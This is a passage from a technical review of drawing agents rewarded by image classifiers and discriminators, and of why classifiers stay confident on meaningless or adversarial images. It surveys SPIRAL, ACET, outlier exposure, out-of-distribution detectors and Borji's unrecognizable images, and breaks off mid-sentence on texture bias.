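where $x_j$ is the amount of ink at pixel *j*, $W_{3j}$ is that pixel's weight and $b_3$ is a constant. Training should make the weights positive where threes tend to have ink and other digits don't. It should make them negative where the reverse holds, such as on the left side, where an 8 closes its loops and a 3 is open. The weights then work as a template. Ink on the template raises the score and ink elsewhere lowers it, so scribbling over the whole canvas is a poor strategy, and a continuous line does best by tracing the shape of a 3.

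A convolutional network has no such fixed template and depends less on exact position, so fragments scattered around the canvas might add up to a high score without forming a digit.

This explanation is an inference, since Akten and Grierson don't examine the weights. But it fits their remark that the shallow model led to a limited variety of images and the deep ones to a wider range, because a single template allows only a few good drawings, all in about the same position.

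It also suggests that the pen is partly responsible for the result. A search that could darken any pixel independently would need only the few pixels with the largest weights, and the image might look like scattered dots. Logistic regression may therefore have false positives of its own that a continuous line can't easily produce.

Akten and Grierson planned to try image priors, which restrict a search to plausible pictures, or adversarial networks, but Akten dropped the project and turned to generating text. A year later, David Ha and Douglas Eck at Google built Sketch-RNN, which did much of what Akten had wanted and can complete a sketch that a person has begun. It learned from sequences of people's pen strokes, without a classifier judging its drawings. Google had collected more than 50 million drawings recorded this way, and no comparable collection was publicly available when Akten and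 Grierson did their work.

### A critic that trains on the agent's own drawings

In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (2018), Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the image-making network with an agent that operates a paint program. They called the system SPIRAL.

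At each step, the agent's network takes in the canvas and its own previous command, then issues a new one. A command sets where a curved stroke bends and where it ends, each on a grid of 32 by 32 positions. It also sets the brush's pressure, size and color, and whether to paint or just move. Not counting brush sizes, that allows more than 80 billion strokes, compared with Akten and Grierson's 14 moves. According to DeepMind (2018), the untrained agent draws random strokes.

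After about 20 commands, the discriminator scores the finished picture, and this score is the agent's only reward apart from a few small penalties. Training then makes commands more likely if they led to a higher reward than expected. Meanwhile, the discriminator trains on real images and on the agent's pictures. Its weights change so as to reduce

$$L_D=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{drawn}}[D(x)]+R$$

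Here $D(x)$ is the score of image *x*, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over either real or drawn images. Reducing the loss raises the scores of real images and lowers those of drawn ones. The last term, *R*, penalizes scores that change too sharply between similar images.

This training directly counteracts false positives. Suppose the agent finds a scribble that scores 5 when real faces average 3. It will start to produce more like it, but these then enter the discriminator's training data as examples of drawn images, and their score falls. Inception-v3's weights were fixed, so its score for the "meerkat" scribble would stay at 99.999% however often the program drew it. Nguyen and colleagues had also added fooling images to the training data, but in separate rounds and as a separate class, whereas SPIRAL corrects its discriminator throughout training.

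SPIRAL's discriminator also learns to distinguish real images from drawn ones, whereas Inception-v3 compares 1,000 classes with one another. An image that resembles nothing in the dataset is therefore unlikely to score well once the discriminator has trained on images like it. The disadvantage is that the agent learns to imitate a whole dataset, so an agent that draws meerkats would need a collection of meerkat images and a separate training run.

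Training the discriminator alongside the agent does not remove false positives everywhere. The discriminator's only machine-made training examples are the agent's own drawings, taken from a store of 20 batches of 64, or 1,280 drawings. An old trick disappears from the store soon after the agent stops using it, so the discriminator could in principle be fooled by it again. Ganin and colleagues report no test in which a new search tries to fool a finished discriminator. Their results show that the discriminator can guide the agent it trains with, but not that it is hard to fool.

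### What SPIRAL drew and what it cost

On MNIST, the agent learned to draw clearly recognizable digits from scratch. Ganin and colleagues helped it by penalizing it for starting a new continuous line and for leaving the canvas without visible strokes. Results were worse on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets with only 20 examples of each character.

The agent did better when it had a particular image to reproduce. In this version, the discriminator receives the target image along with the agent's picture. The agent copied Omniglot characters convincingly and could also copy other kinds of line drawings. Its 20-stroke copies of celebrity photographs were blurry, but they matched the background, the position of the face and the color of the hair. Later strokes often completely covered earlier ones, so the agent wasted many of its strokes.

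Copying gives the best check on whether the agent was merely exploiting its critic, because the copy can be compared with its target pixel by pixel. When the discriminator supplied the reward, the pixel difference fell as training went on, and it fell further than when Ganin and colleagues rewarded the agent directly for reducing it. With the direct reward, the agent failed to learn reasonable copies of Omniglot characters or faces, while the discriminator's reward worked for both.

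This is surprising, because in theory pixel difference is itself an optimal discriminator for copying, and it can't give a meaningless scribble a perfect score. A small experiment with images of a single solid circle suggests why it works badly in practice. If the agent's circle doesn't overlap the target circle, moving it slightly closer leaves the pixel difference unchanged, so the reward doesn't indicate which way to move. A trained discriminator's score rose more steadily as the circle approached the target.

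Training SPIRAL took a lot of computing power. Ganin and colleagues trained 12 copies of the system at a time to find good settings, each with 64 drawing processes and two jobs on graphics processors. The discriminator judged the pictures at only 64 by 64 pixels. Akten and Grierson had used a laptop and a downloadable classifier. Ganin and colleagues suggest adding Monte Carlo tree search to SPIRAL, which would combine Akten and Grierson's search method with a critic that keeps learning.

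### Line drawings from a critic trained on photographs

Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, changed how the agent gets its reward. Their system, SPIRAL++, scores the canvas after every step and rewards the agent for the improvement:

$$r_t=D(\text{canvas after step }t)-D(\text{canvas before step }t)$$

Agents rewarded only at the end learned to use only about the last 15 to 60 steps, however many they had. One agent spent 156 of its 199 steps on bright strokes that it later painted over. Agents rewarded at every step used up to 1,000 steps and produced fairly realistic faces.

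Mellor and colleagues got good agents even when the agents considered only the next step's reward. The discriminator's score must therefore tend to rise throughout a drawing, from blank canvas to finished face. Akten and Grierson's program had to look about 100 moves ahead, perhaps because the first few lines of a meerkat barely raise a photograph classifier's score.

Mellor and colleagues also limited how strongly each layer of the discriminator could amplify differences between images, a technique called spectral normalization. The agents then painted finer details, such as eyes and mouths. Ten agents shared one discriminator, so it trained on a wider range of pictures. The agents sometimes developed different styles.

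Mellor and colleagues fixed a flaw in how the critic judged copies. SPIRAL's discriminator received the target paired with either the agent's copy or the target itself, so it could spot the copy by checking whether the two images were identical. That check does not measure how close a copy is. SPIRAL++ instead shows the discriminator one half of the target beside the opposite half of either the copy or the target, so it has to judge whether the halves belong together. The resulting copies resembled their targets more in content than pixel by pixel. For example, if the person in the photograph had a broad smile, the drawn mouth was open wider.

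The most striking results came from agents limited to fewer than 20 strokes. Many drew a face as a large circle with dots for eyes and single lines for the nose and mouth, although neither the agents nor the discriminator had received any human drawings. This is evidence against explaining the meerkat scribble by the simple claim that a critic trained only on photographs can't lead to a legible line drawing.

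The discriminator always told the drawings from the photographs with high confidence, but its score was still useful because it ranked some drawings above others. A critic for drawings may therefore not need to classify a good drawing as real, as long as it scores the good drawing above a scribble. Inception-v3 did not meet this condition, because it scored scribbles at the very top of its scale.

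But the face photographs were easier material than ImageNet's. They were cropped and aligned, so the eyes were always in about the same place, much as MNIST's digits are centered. When Mellor and colleagues trained agents on single ImageNet classes, with about 1,000 photographs each, the results were less reliable. Some copies had the right structure, such as masts on catamarans, but the researchers describe the published examples as cherry-picked. For daisies and telephones they used artificial photographs, which tend to have centered objects and less cluttered backgrounds. A consistent layout may have helped with both the faces and Akten and Grierson's "3".

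When Mellor and colleagues gave agents an unsuitable tool, a black brush, and trained the discriminator on color photographs, the agents often drew recognizable faces, but each agent drew only minor variations on a single face. The agents had found something that scored relatively well and repeated it, which is called mode collapse. That behavior would be useless in a program meant to draw a different cat each time.

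Mellor and colleagues call their evidence mostly qualitative. They chose which agents to show and did not ask people to identify the drawings. The published faces are easy to recognize, but the paper doesn't measure how often an agent trained this way succeeds.

### Rewards from classifiers trained on sketches

A classifier trained on drawings might be a better critic of drawings than one trained on photographs. *Learning Deep Sketch Abstraction* (Muhammad, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used such a classifier to simplify sketches. The classifier takes a sketch as input in the form of a sequence of pen positions. It was trained on nine categories from QuickDraw, Google's collection of drawings by the public, with 70,000 sketches per category, and it labeled 97% of test sketches correctly.

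The agent goes through an existing sketch in segments of five points and decides whether to keep or delete each one. In the basic version, its reward is +1 for each segment it deletes and −5 for each one it keeps. At the end, it receives +100 if the classifier still labels the sketch correctly and −100 if not.

An average test sketch has about 13 segments. Each of the first 12 decisions has its own points, and the last step brings only the final reward. Keeping everything scores 40 points in total, deleting six segments without changing the label scores 76, and deleting all 12 and losing the label scores −88. The agent therefore learns to delete as much as it can without changing the classifier's answer. A second version also uses the classifier's ranking of the right category after each decision, which gives the agent more information about the effect of a single segment.

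At the strongest setting, the second version removed about 40% of the points, and the classifier still labeled 70.4% of the sketches correctly. When a similar amount was removed, accuracy was 64.2% with random deletion and 68.0% with the basic reward. With about 20% of the points removed, the second version led random deletion by only 3.2 percentage points. The agent had learned something about which parts matter, but most of the sketches the classifier still labeled correctly after heavy deletion would probably have been labeled correctly after random deletion too.

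Muhammad and colleagues evidently measured recognition with the same classifier that supplied the reward, so the scores could partly reflect reward hacking. In their only test of these drawings with people, ten users chose the more attractive of two simplified sketches, and they preferred the agent's version to the random one 64.3% of the time. This suggests that the agent wasn't ruining the drawings, but the users weren't asked to identify what the sketches showed.

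The agent can only delete parts of a sketch that a person has already made, so it could hardly have produced the kind of scribble that Akten and Grierson got. At worst, it deletes too much. *Goal-Driven Sequential Data Abstraction* (2019) extended the idea with rewards from two recognition models, one for a sketch's category and one for its attributes. Its agent also starts from a finished sketch, and it keeps different strokes depending on the goal.

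Other researchers avoided classifiers altogether. In *Learning to Sketch with Deep Q Networks and Demonstrated Strokes* (2018), an agent draws stroke by stroke and gets the highest reward for reproducing a reference image exactly, so a scribble can't earn that reward unless the reference is also a scribble. But the agent needs a picture to copy, a requirement Akten and Grierson had wanted to avoid.

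### Whether sketch classifiers are reliable critics

Later tests show that classifiers trained on sketches also have weaknesses. In *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks*, Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) looked for small deletions that would change a classifier's answer. They used the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each stroke or point contributed to the answer, then removed either one short stroke or up to 15 separate points.

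Removing points lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 63.7% on QuickDraw's 345 categories, and from 74.9% to 68.1% on TU-Berlin, a set of sketches in 250 categories. Removing one stroke of at most 15 points had a slightly smaller effect. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues present this as a vulnerability, but it is mild. They had full access to the network and chose the most damaging deletions they could find, yet the great majority of correct answers stayed correct. They don't compare these deletions with random ones of the same size.

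Changes to a sketch's position or shape can reduce a classifier's accuracy far more. *SSR-GNNs* (2022) tested several types of classifier on two subsets of QuickDraw under spatial transformations. One type scored 0% on both subsets, while another scored 73.0% and 64.2%. A drawing agent can start anywhere on the canvas, so a critic of the type that scored 0% could reject a good drawing because of its position.

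This complicates Akten's diagnosis that a classifier that is too tolerant makes a poor critic. Logistic regression tolerates very little, which may be why it led to a legible "3", but this strictness also limits the agent to a few drawings in one position. A critic for a program that draws a new cat each time has to accept cats of many shapes in many places while rejecting scribble.

These tests altered sketches that people had made, so they don't show what would happen if an agent drew from a blank page for a sketch-trained classifier. The closest case is Akten and Grierson's LeNet-style network, which was trained on the pen strokes of MNIST, and they report that it also led to scribble. Nguyen and colleagues had already fooled a similar network with their searches. Training a classifier on strokes therefore doesn't seem enough to make it a safe critic for an agent that can draw anything.

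## Why confidence stays high far from the training images (from 2014)

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the region a classifier assigns to a class extends far beyond the photographs of that class, but they could not explain why the network would be confident there. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that this happens because networks consist largely of weighted sums, which keep growing as their inputs grow, even when those inputs are larger than any in the training images.

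### How a weighted sum extrapolates

Suppose someone changes every pixel value fed to a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, by a small amount ε, raising values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Each change raises the logit. With *n* values and weights of average size *m*, the total rise is *εmn*.

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value changes by an invisible 0.007 in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by about 10.5. In a softmax over 1,000 otherwise tied classes, that lead gives 97% confidence. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the logit by only about 0.03.

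Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for this to matter. Most use the rectified linear unit, or **ReLU**, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Designers choose such units because they make networks easier to train. When the researchers steadily changed the pixel values of an image of a 4 in one fixed direction, the network's logits changed almost linearly, and its predictions became extreme as the image turned into nonsense.

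To test this on meaningless inputs, which they call "rubbish class" examples, they gave several classifiers images of random static. They drew each pixel value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted a mistake whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Trained on | Mistakes on static | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
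| Maxout network (close relative of a ReLU network) | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| The same, with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax regression is another name for multinomial logistic regression, the method that guided Akten and Grierson's pen to a legible "3". It evidently has many false positives too, although the pen didn't draw any.

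The static in this test was more extreme than any picture, though. About two thirds of its values would be darker than black or brighter than white on the 0-to-1 scale that the researchers used for MNIST elsewhere in the paper. The error rates are therefore better evidence about the effect of distance from the training data than about static that a screen could display. Nguyen and colleagues started their pixel search from static that did not fool AlexNet so easily, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a search may be necessary on ImageNet.

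Random static also produces false positives for only some classes. The maxout network labeled 45.3% of its false positives "5" and none "8". To get a chosen class, the researchers took one gradient step from the static. On CIFAR-10 this worked 75.3% of the time on average, with rates from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the stripes and symmetry in Nguyen and colleagues' images came from the CPPN encoding, and that a false positive doesn't need them.

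Linearity may also explain why images that fool one network often fool another. If networks trained on the same data learn similar weights, the same directions should raise the same logits in each. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with adversarial digits that both a maxout network and a second classifier got wrong. Softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and a radial-basis network did so 54.3% of the time.

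*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports experiments that support an earlier finding that linear behavior alone does not produce adversarial examples. The dispute over linearity is about small changes to real photographs. For inputs far from the data, there is a proof that confidence can stay high.

### Why a ReLU network becomes certain along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. The proof covers convolutional and residual networks as well as simpler ones, provided they use ReLU or similar units and end in an ordinary linear layer.

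Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides and no dents, so a straight line that leaves a region never comes back to it.

Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it along a ray from the origin. The ray can cross only finitely many regions and can't return to any of them, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class *k* is

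$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

where $v_k$ holds that region's weights for class *k* and $a_k$ is the constant. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ gains on every other class at a steady rate, so its lead grows without limit and softmax turns that lead into a probability approaching 1. The only exceptions are ties for the largest value. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which leaves ties only along a negligible share of rays.

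Suppose there are two classes, the constants cancel, and the leading logit is ahead by 0.8. The classifier's confidence in that class is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69%. Multiplying every input value by ten puts the input ten times as far from the origin. This raises the lead to 8 and the confidence to 99.97%, although the input contains no more evidence for the class than before.

**Temperature scaling**, a common way to reduce overconfidence, divides all the logits by a fixed number before the softmax. Dividing by ten would bring the 99.97% back down to 69%, but multiplying the input by ten again would bring it back up. Temperature scaling can correct a classifier's average confidence on familiar photographs, but it can't stop confidence from rising as the input is scaled up, because the divisor is fixed and the lead has no limit.

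### What changes when pixel values are limited

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. If one pixel is already at its maximum, any scaling up produces an invalid image. Whether a network becomes overconfident before the image reaches that limit has to be tested by experiment.

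They tested it with 10,000 images of random static, multiplying each by the smallest factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then capped every pixel value at the maximum, which made the images valid again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still got more than 95% confidence.

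These images are valid, but they aren't typical static. Multiplying uniform static by 28.1 puts about 96% of its color values at the maximum, which leaves a nearly white picture with scattered specks.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, searched for high-confidence images close to ordinary static. For each dataset, they took 200 images of static and looked in the neighborhood of each for the image with the highest confidence. They checked that these neighborhoods contained no training or test images. On all five datasets, every search against a standard network found an image that received higher confidence than the median real test image. The networks and pictures were small, with at most 100 classes, so the success rate can't be applied to ImageNet. But standard networks can evidently assign high confidence to meaningless images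 near static, even when all the pixel values are valid.

The growth along a ray can't be the whole explanation. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note that it doesn't occur in networks with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard spread and so keeps the logits within fixed limits however extreme the input is. Vision transformers normally have layer normalization, yet Gupta and colleagues found ViT-B/16 the easiest classifier to fool. Limited logits can still produce 99% confidence if the limit is high enough.

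### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

A radial-basis-function network, or **RBF network**, compares an input with stored examples instead of computing weighted sums of pixels. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyzed, the logit of class *k* is

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

where $x_l$ is a training image, $\alpha_{kl}$ is its weight for the class, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from all the training images, every term is close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each of ten classes about 10%. Hein and colleagues proved this as well, with an explicit distance beyond which it holds.

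This explains the RBF network's perfect score on static. Its confidence was also appropriately low when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on adversarial digits. It got 55.4% of them wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

But such a network generalizes poorly. A "3" shifted a few pixels sideways is still a "3", but its pixel-by-pixel distance from every stored "3" may be large. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deep networks with similar units, and every version that resisted adversarial changes made many errors even on its training data.

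*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) used RBF units only in the last layer, where they compare learned features instead of pixels, and rejected inputs that fell below a threshold. These networks resisted several adversarial attacks. But this method can only reject meaningless images whose features are unusual, and a search may find one whose features look normal.

### Training a network to be unsure about noise

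Hein and colleagues also tried to fix ordinary networks by changing their training. Their simpler method, **CEDA**, fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalizes the network for being confident about them, so that it learns to divide its probability evenly among the classes. They made the noise from random values or from photographs with shuffled pixels, then blurred it slightly.

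Goodfellow and colleagues had already found the weakness of this approach. After training on static, their maxout network made no mistakes on new static, but one gradient step from the static still fooled it. Hein and colleagues therefore developed **ACET**, which trains on the worst image near each noise image. The network minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\right]$$

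The first part is the usual loss on labeled photographs. In the second part, *z* is a noise image and *u* is any image whose pixel values are all within 0.3 of those in *z*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of training uses 40 gradient steps to search for the *u* that gives the network its highest confidence in any class, then trains the network to lower that confidence. λ sets the weight of the second part.

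The table gives the average confidence in the top class. "Searched noise" comes from a stronger, 200-step search near each noise image. A network that assigned equal confidence to every class would give 10% on the first three datasets and 1% on CIFAR-100.

| Trained on | Standard, noise | Standard, searched noise | CEDA, noise | CEDA, searched noise | ACET, searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
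| MNIST | 46.3% | 100% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 100% | 10.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 100% | 10.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 100% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

CEDA appears to work perfectly until someone searches for meaningless images that still get high confidence. ACET holds up under that search and loses almost no accuracy. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for standard training.

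But ACET mainly protects against the kind of image it trains on. When Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of static and clipped them to the valid range, the SVHN network trained with ACET was more than 95% confident in 50.2% of the images. ACET also didn't lower the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence in photographs from CIFAR-100, which has none of the same classes. That average was 76.4% with or without ACET. A line drawing on a white page is also very unlike the blurred noise ACET trains on, so these results give little reason to expect that ACET would lower a classifier's confidence in scribble.

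### Training on unrelated images

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real pictures instead of noise. They took a trained classifier and trained it further on a mix of its usual photographs and varied images from the web, rewarding it for spreading probability evenly across the classes on the web images.

The researchers set a confidence threshold that let through only 5% of unfamiliar test images, which came from sources the network had not trained on. They then counted how many familiar photographs the threshold wrongly rejected. Outlier exposure cut false rejections from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A house-number classifier trained with outlier photographs even became better at rejecting emojis.

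The variety of the outlier images mattered more than their number. About 50,000 web images worked nearly as well as the full collection of 80 million, but using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. Photographs with added noise didn't help either, because the network quickly learned to recognize the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar when their network learned to use its extra class to detect the style of CPPN images.

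Meinke and Hein searched near static for images that would fool a classifier trained with outlier exposure. The search succeeded every time on all five datasets, even though the same classifier had separated ordinary static from real test images almost perfectly. The search fooled ACET far less often, with success rates between 0% and 3.5%.

### Networks with a guarantee

Meinke and Hein built a network, CCU, whose low confidence in certain areas they could prove. It combines a classifier with two simple generative models, one of the familiar images and one of varied web images. Its probability for label *y* is

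$$p(y|x)=\frac{p_{\text{cls}}(y|x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac{1}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's answer, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two models' estimates of how likely the image is, and *M* is the number of classes. Where the image looks familiar, the classifier's answer dominates. Where it looks like an outlier, every class gets close to 1/*M*.

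Each generative model is a sum of 100 bell curves. Meinke and Hein keep the outlier curves at least twice as wide as the familiar ones, so the outlier curves fade more slowly with distance and always dominate far from the data. More powerful generative models lack this guarantee, because there is no direct way to control what they do far from their training images.

Meinke and Hein searched neighborhoods where they could prove that CCU's confidence never exceeds 1.1 times an even split, or 11% with ten classes, so the search failed against CCU every time. CCU raised the error rate from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. The proof covers only areas around static and areas far from all the data, so it doesn't apply to a pattern of red stitching on white that lies closer to the photographs.

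Rashid and colleagues found a way to get low confidence far from the training images without a generative model. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar images, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, but computes its logit from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights. If the features grow tenfold, the ordinary logits grow about tenfold and the extra logit about a hundredfold, so far enough from the training images the extra class must have the highest logit.

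A test of PreLoad used random values multiplied by 10,000 and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of these extreme inputs, and PreLoad accepted none. The extreme inputs are not valid images, though. On unfamiliar inputs with valid pixel values, the CIFAR-10 version of PreLoad accepted 6.0% and a standard network accepted 51.1%. A network with an ordinary extra class trained on the same outliers accepted 5.7%, so the improvement on actual images seems to come from the training data rather than the squared features.

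### Detectors for unfamiliar images

Another option is to leave the classifier as it is and add a detector that flags out-of-distribution inputs. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list many, and four scores recur in the experiments:

- **Maximum softmax probability** is simply the classifier's confidence. The detector flags an image if it is low.
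- **ODIN** is the confidence after temperature scaling and a small change to the pixels that makes familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate.
- **Energy** is computed from the logits as $-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. It uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax ignores, and the detector flags an image if the energy is high.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an image's features, usually from one of the last layers, lie from the average features of the nearest class. It allows for how widely the training images vary in each direction.

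Published results for such detectors warrant some caution. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined the collections that researchers commonly use as unfamiliar images for ImageNet classifiers. In some of them, more than half of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's classes, so a test could penalize a detector for correctly treating those images as familiar.

Contaminated test sets distort the average score, but detectors can also fail when a program searches for images that score high. In Meinke and Hein's tests, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance failed every time on all five datasets when the program searched near static, though both did well on ordinary static.

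### Borji's unrecognizable photographs

The most detailed test of detectors on images that people can't recognize is by Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. Borji's images reverse the usual adversarial example: the photograph changes a great deal and the label stays the same, an idea first set out in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2022), an earlier paper with the same main title. If $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the altered version, *y* the correct label and *f* the classifier, the requirement is

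$$\|x'-x\|_2\ge\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y$$

The procedure repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and clips values outside the valid range. Whenever the image is less than ε from the original, the procedure pushes it back out to that distance. Sixty steps are enough. The largest distance in the CIFAR-10 tests was 16, equivalent to changing each color value by about 29% of the full range if the change is spread evenly.

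A ResNet-18 classifier kept the correct label with about 100% confidence at every distance, even as the pictures became colored noise. Accuracy was 100% by definition because Borji analyzed only images that had kept their label, but the procedure produced such images nearly every time.

The linear argument may explain why this is so easy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, but a linear classifier with ten classes has only nine independent differences between logits. Its confidence doesn't change when the image moves in any of the 3,063 independent directions that don't affect those differences. ResNet-18 is not linear, but it also has far more inputs than outputs.

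#### How unrecognizable the images were

Without a large group of volunteers, Borji relied mainly on other models as stand-ins for people. One was VGG-11, which is also a CIFAR-10 network, and another was a classifier trained on edge maps, which show only outlines. Borji also added random noise of the same size to each photograph, to check whether any change that large would have done as much damage.

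| Distance from the photograph | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, the classifier under attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 93% | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |
| VGG-11, random noise instead | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% |
| Edge-map classifier | 60% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 10.5% |

VGG-11 did better on Borji's images than on random noise, so the procedure preserves something a second network can use. CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, got 24% right at the largest distance on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing.

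On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the procedure made images harder for CLIP to recognize than random noise of the same size did. At the largest distance, CLIP recognized 33% of the images altered to keep ResNet-152 confident and 61% of the noisy ones. A second ImageNet network kept the original label for none of the altered images. But on MNIST, a second network still recognized 94% of the altered digits, so the attacked classifier differs from other observers mostly on photographs.

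Borji also ran a pilot with five people, who chose one of ten labels or "cannot tell". They correctly labeled about 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 63% at distance 5 and 37% at distance 8. At distances 12 and 16, they were right in about 3 of 35 judgments and mostly chose "cannot tell".

Five people are too few for precise figures. They made only 12 judgments at distance 16, and the 95% interval for accuracy there runs from 0% to 25%. The pilot also couldn't show whether people find Borji's images easier or harder than random noise. It does show that people are far less accurate than the classifier, which scored 100%. It also suggests that VGG-11 is a poor substitute for people, since it recognized nearly half of the images at a distance where people recognized hardly any.

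Borji found that the procedure destroys fine texture before edges. By distance 5, the texture had no measurable similarity to the original, while some of the edges survived even at 16. A small vision transformer did worse than a second convolutional network on these images, although Borji had included it because a network that relies more on shape might classify them better.

#### What the detectors caught

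Borji set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary photographs. Maximum softmax probability and energy flagged none of the altered images, because the procedure raises the logit of the correct class, and both detectors score an image as more familiar when that logit is higher. The classifier also appeared perfectly calibrated, since it was fully confident and its labels counted as correct.

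Mahalanobis distance flagged every image, even at distances 1 and 2.5, where the people in the pilot still recognized 88% of the images. It was evidently responding to traces of the procedure in the network's features rather than to whether the picture still showed anything. A drawing program that used it as a filter might throw away recognizable pictures along with meaningless ones.

Borji got images past the detector by adding the Mahalanobis distance it uses, with a weight of 0.001, to the quantity that the search minimizes. The share of images flagged fell from 100% to 0%, while every image kept its label and stayed just as far from the original photograph. The images also passed a second detector fitted to different data, so the search doesn't need access to the exact detector. On the vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance flagged at most 50% of the images even without this change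 to the search.

Adding a detector's score to a drawing program's critic creates the same situation. The program then searches for a drawing that satisfies both the classifier and the detector, and Borji's result suggests that a meaningless image can do that. However, his procedure had the gradients of both, and it could change every pixel freely, which a program limited to pen strokes can't do.

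#### Why adversarial training did not help

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the right label after the most damaging small change to a photograph. Borji's adversarially trained ResNet-18 got 45% of ordinary adversarial examples right, while the undefended network got 0%. But both networks kept their labels on 100% of the unrecognizable images. Compressing the images as JPEGs or randomly resizing them before classification made almost no difference.

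The two kinds of failure need opposite kinds of training. Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its prediction the same, but Borji's images fool networks whose predictions stay the same when they should change. ACET and outlier exposure reward a network for lowering its confidence, but Borji did not test them.

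## Which image features the confidence rests on, and whether people see them (from 2018)

Many of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images contain some detail of the object AlexNet named, such as a baseball's red stitching, but not the object's overall shape. From 2018 on, researchers tested whether networks rely on such details in photographs too, and whether people can see what the networks respond to.

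### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

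Ten people and four networks sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 everyday categories. The people saw each image for 0.2 seconds. The usual score for this test, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

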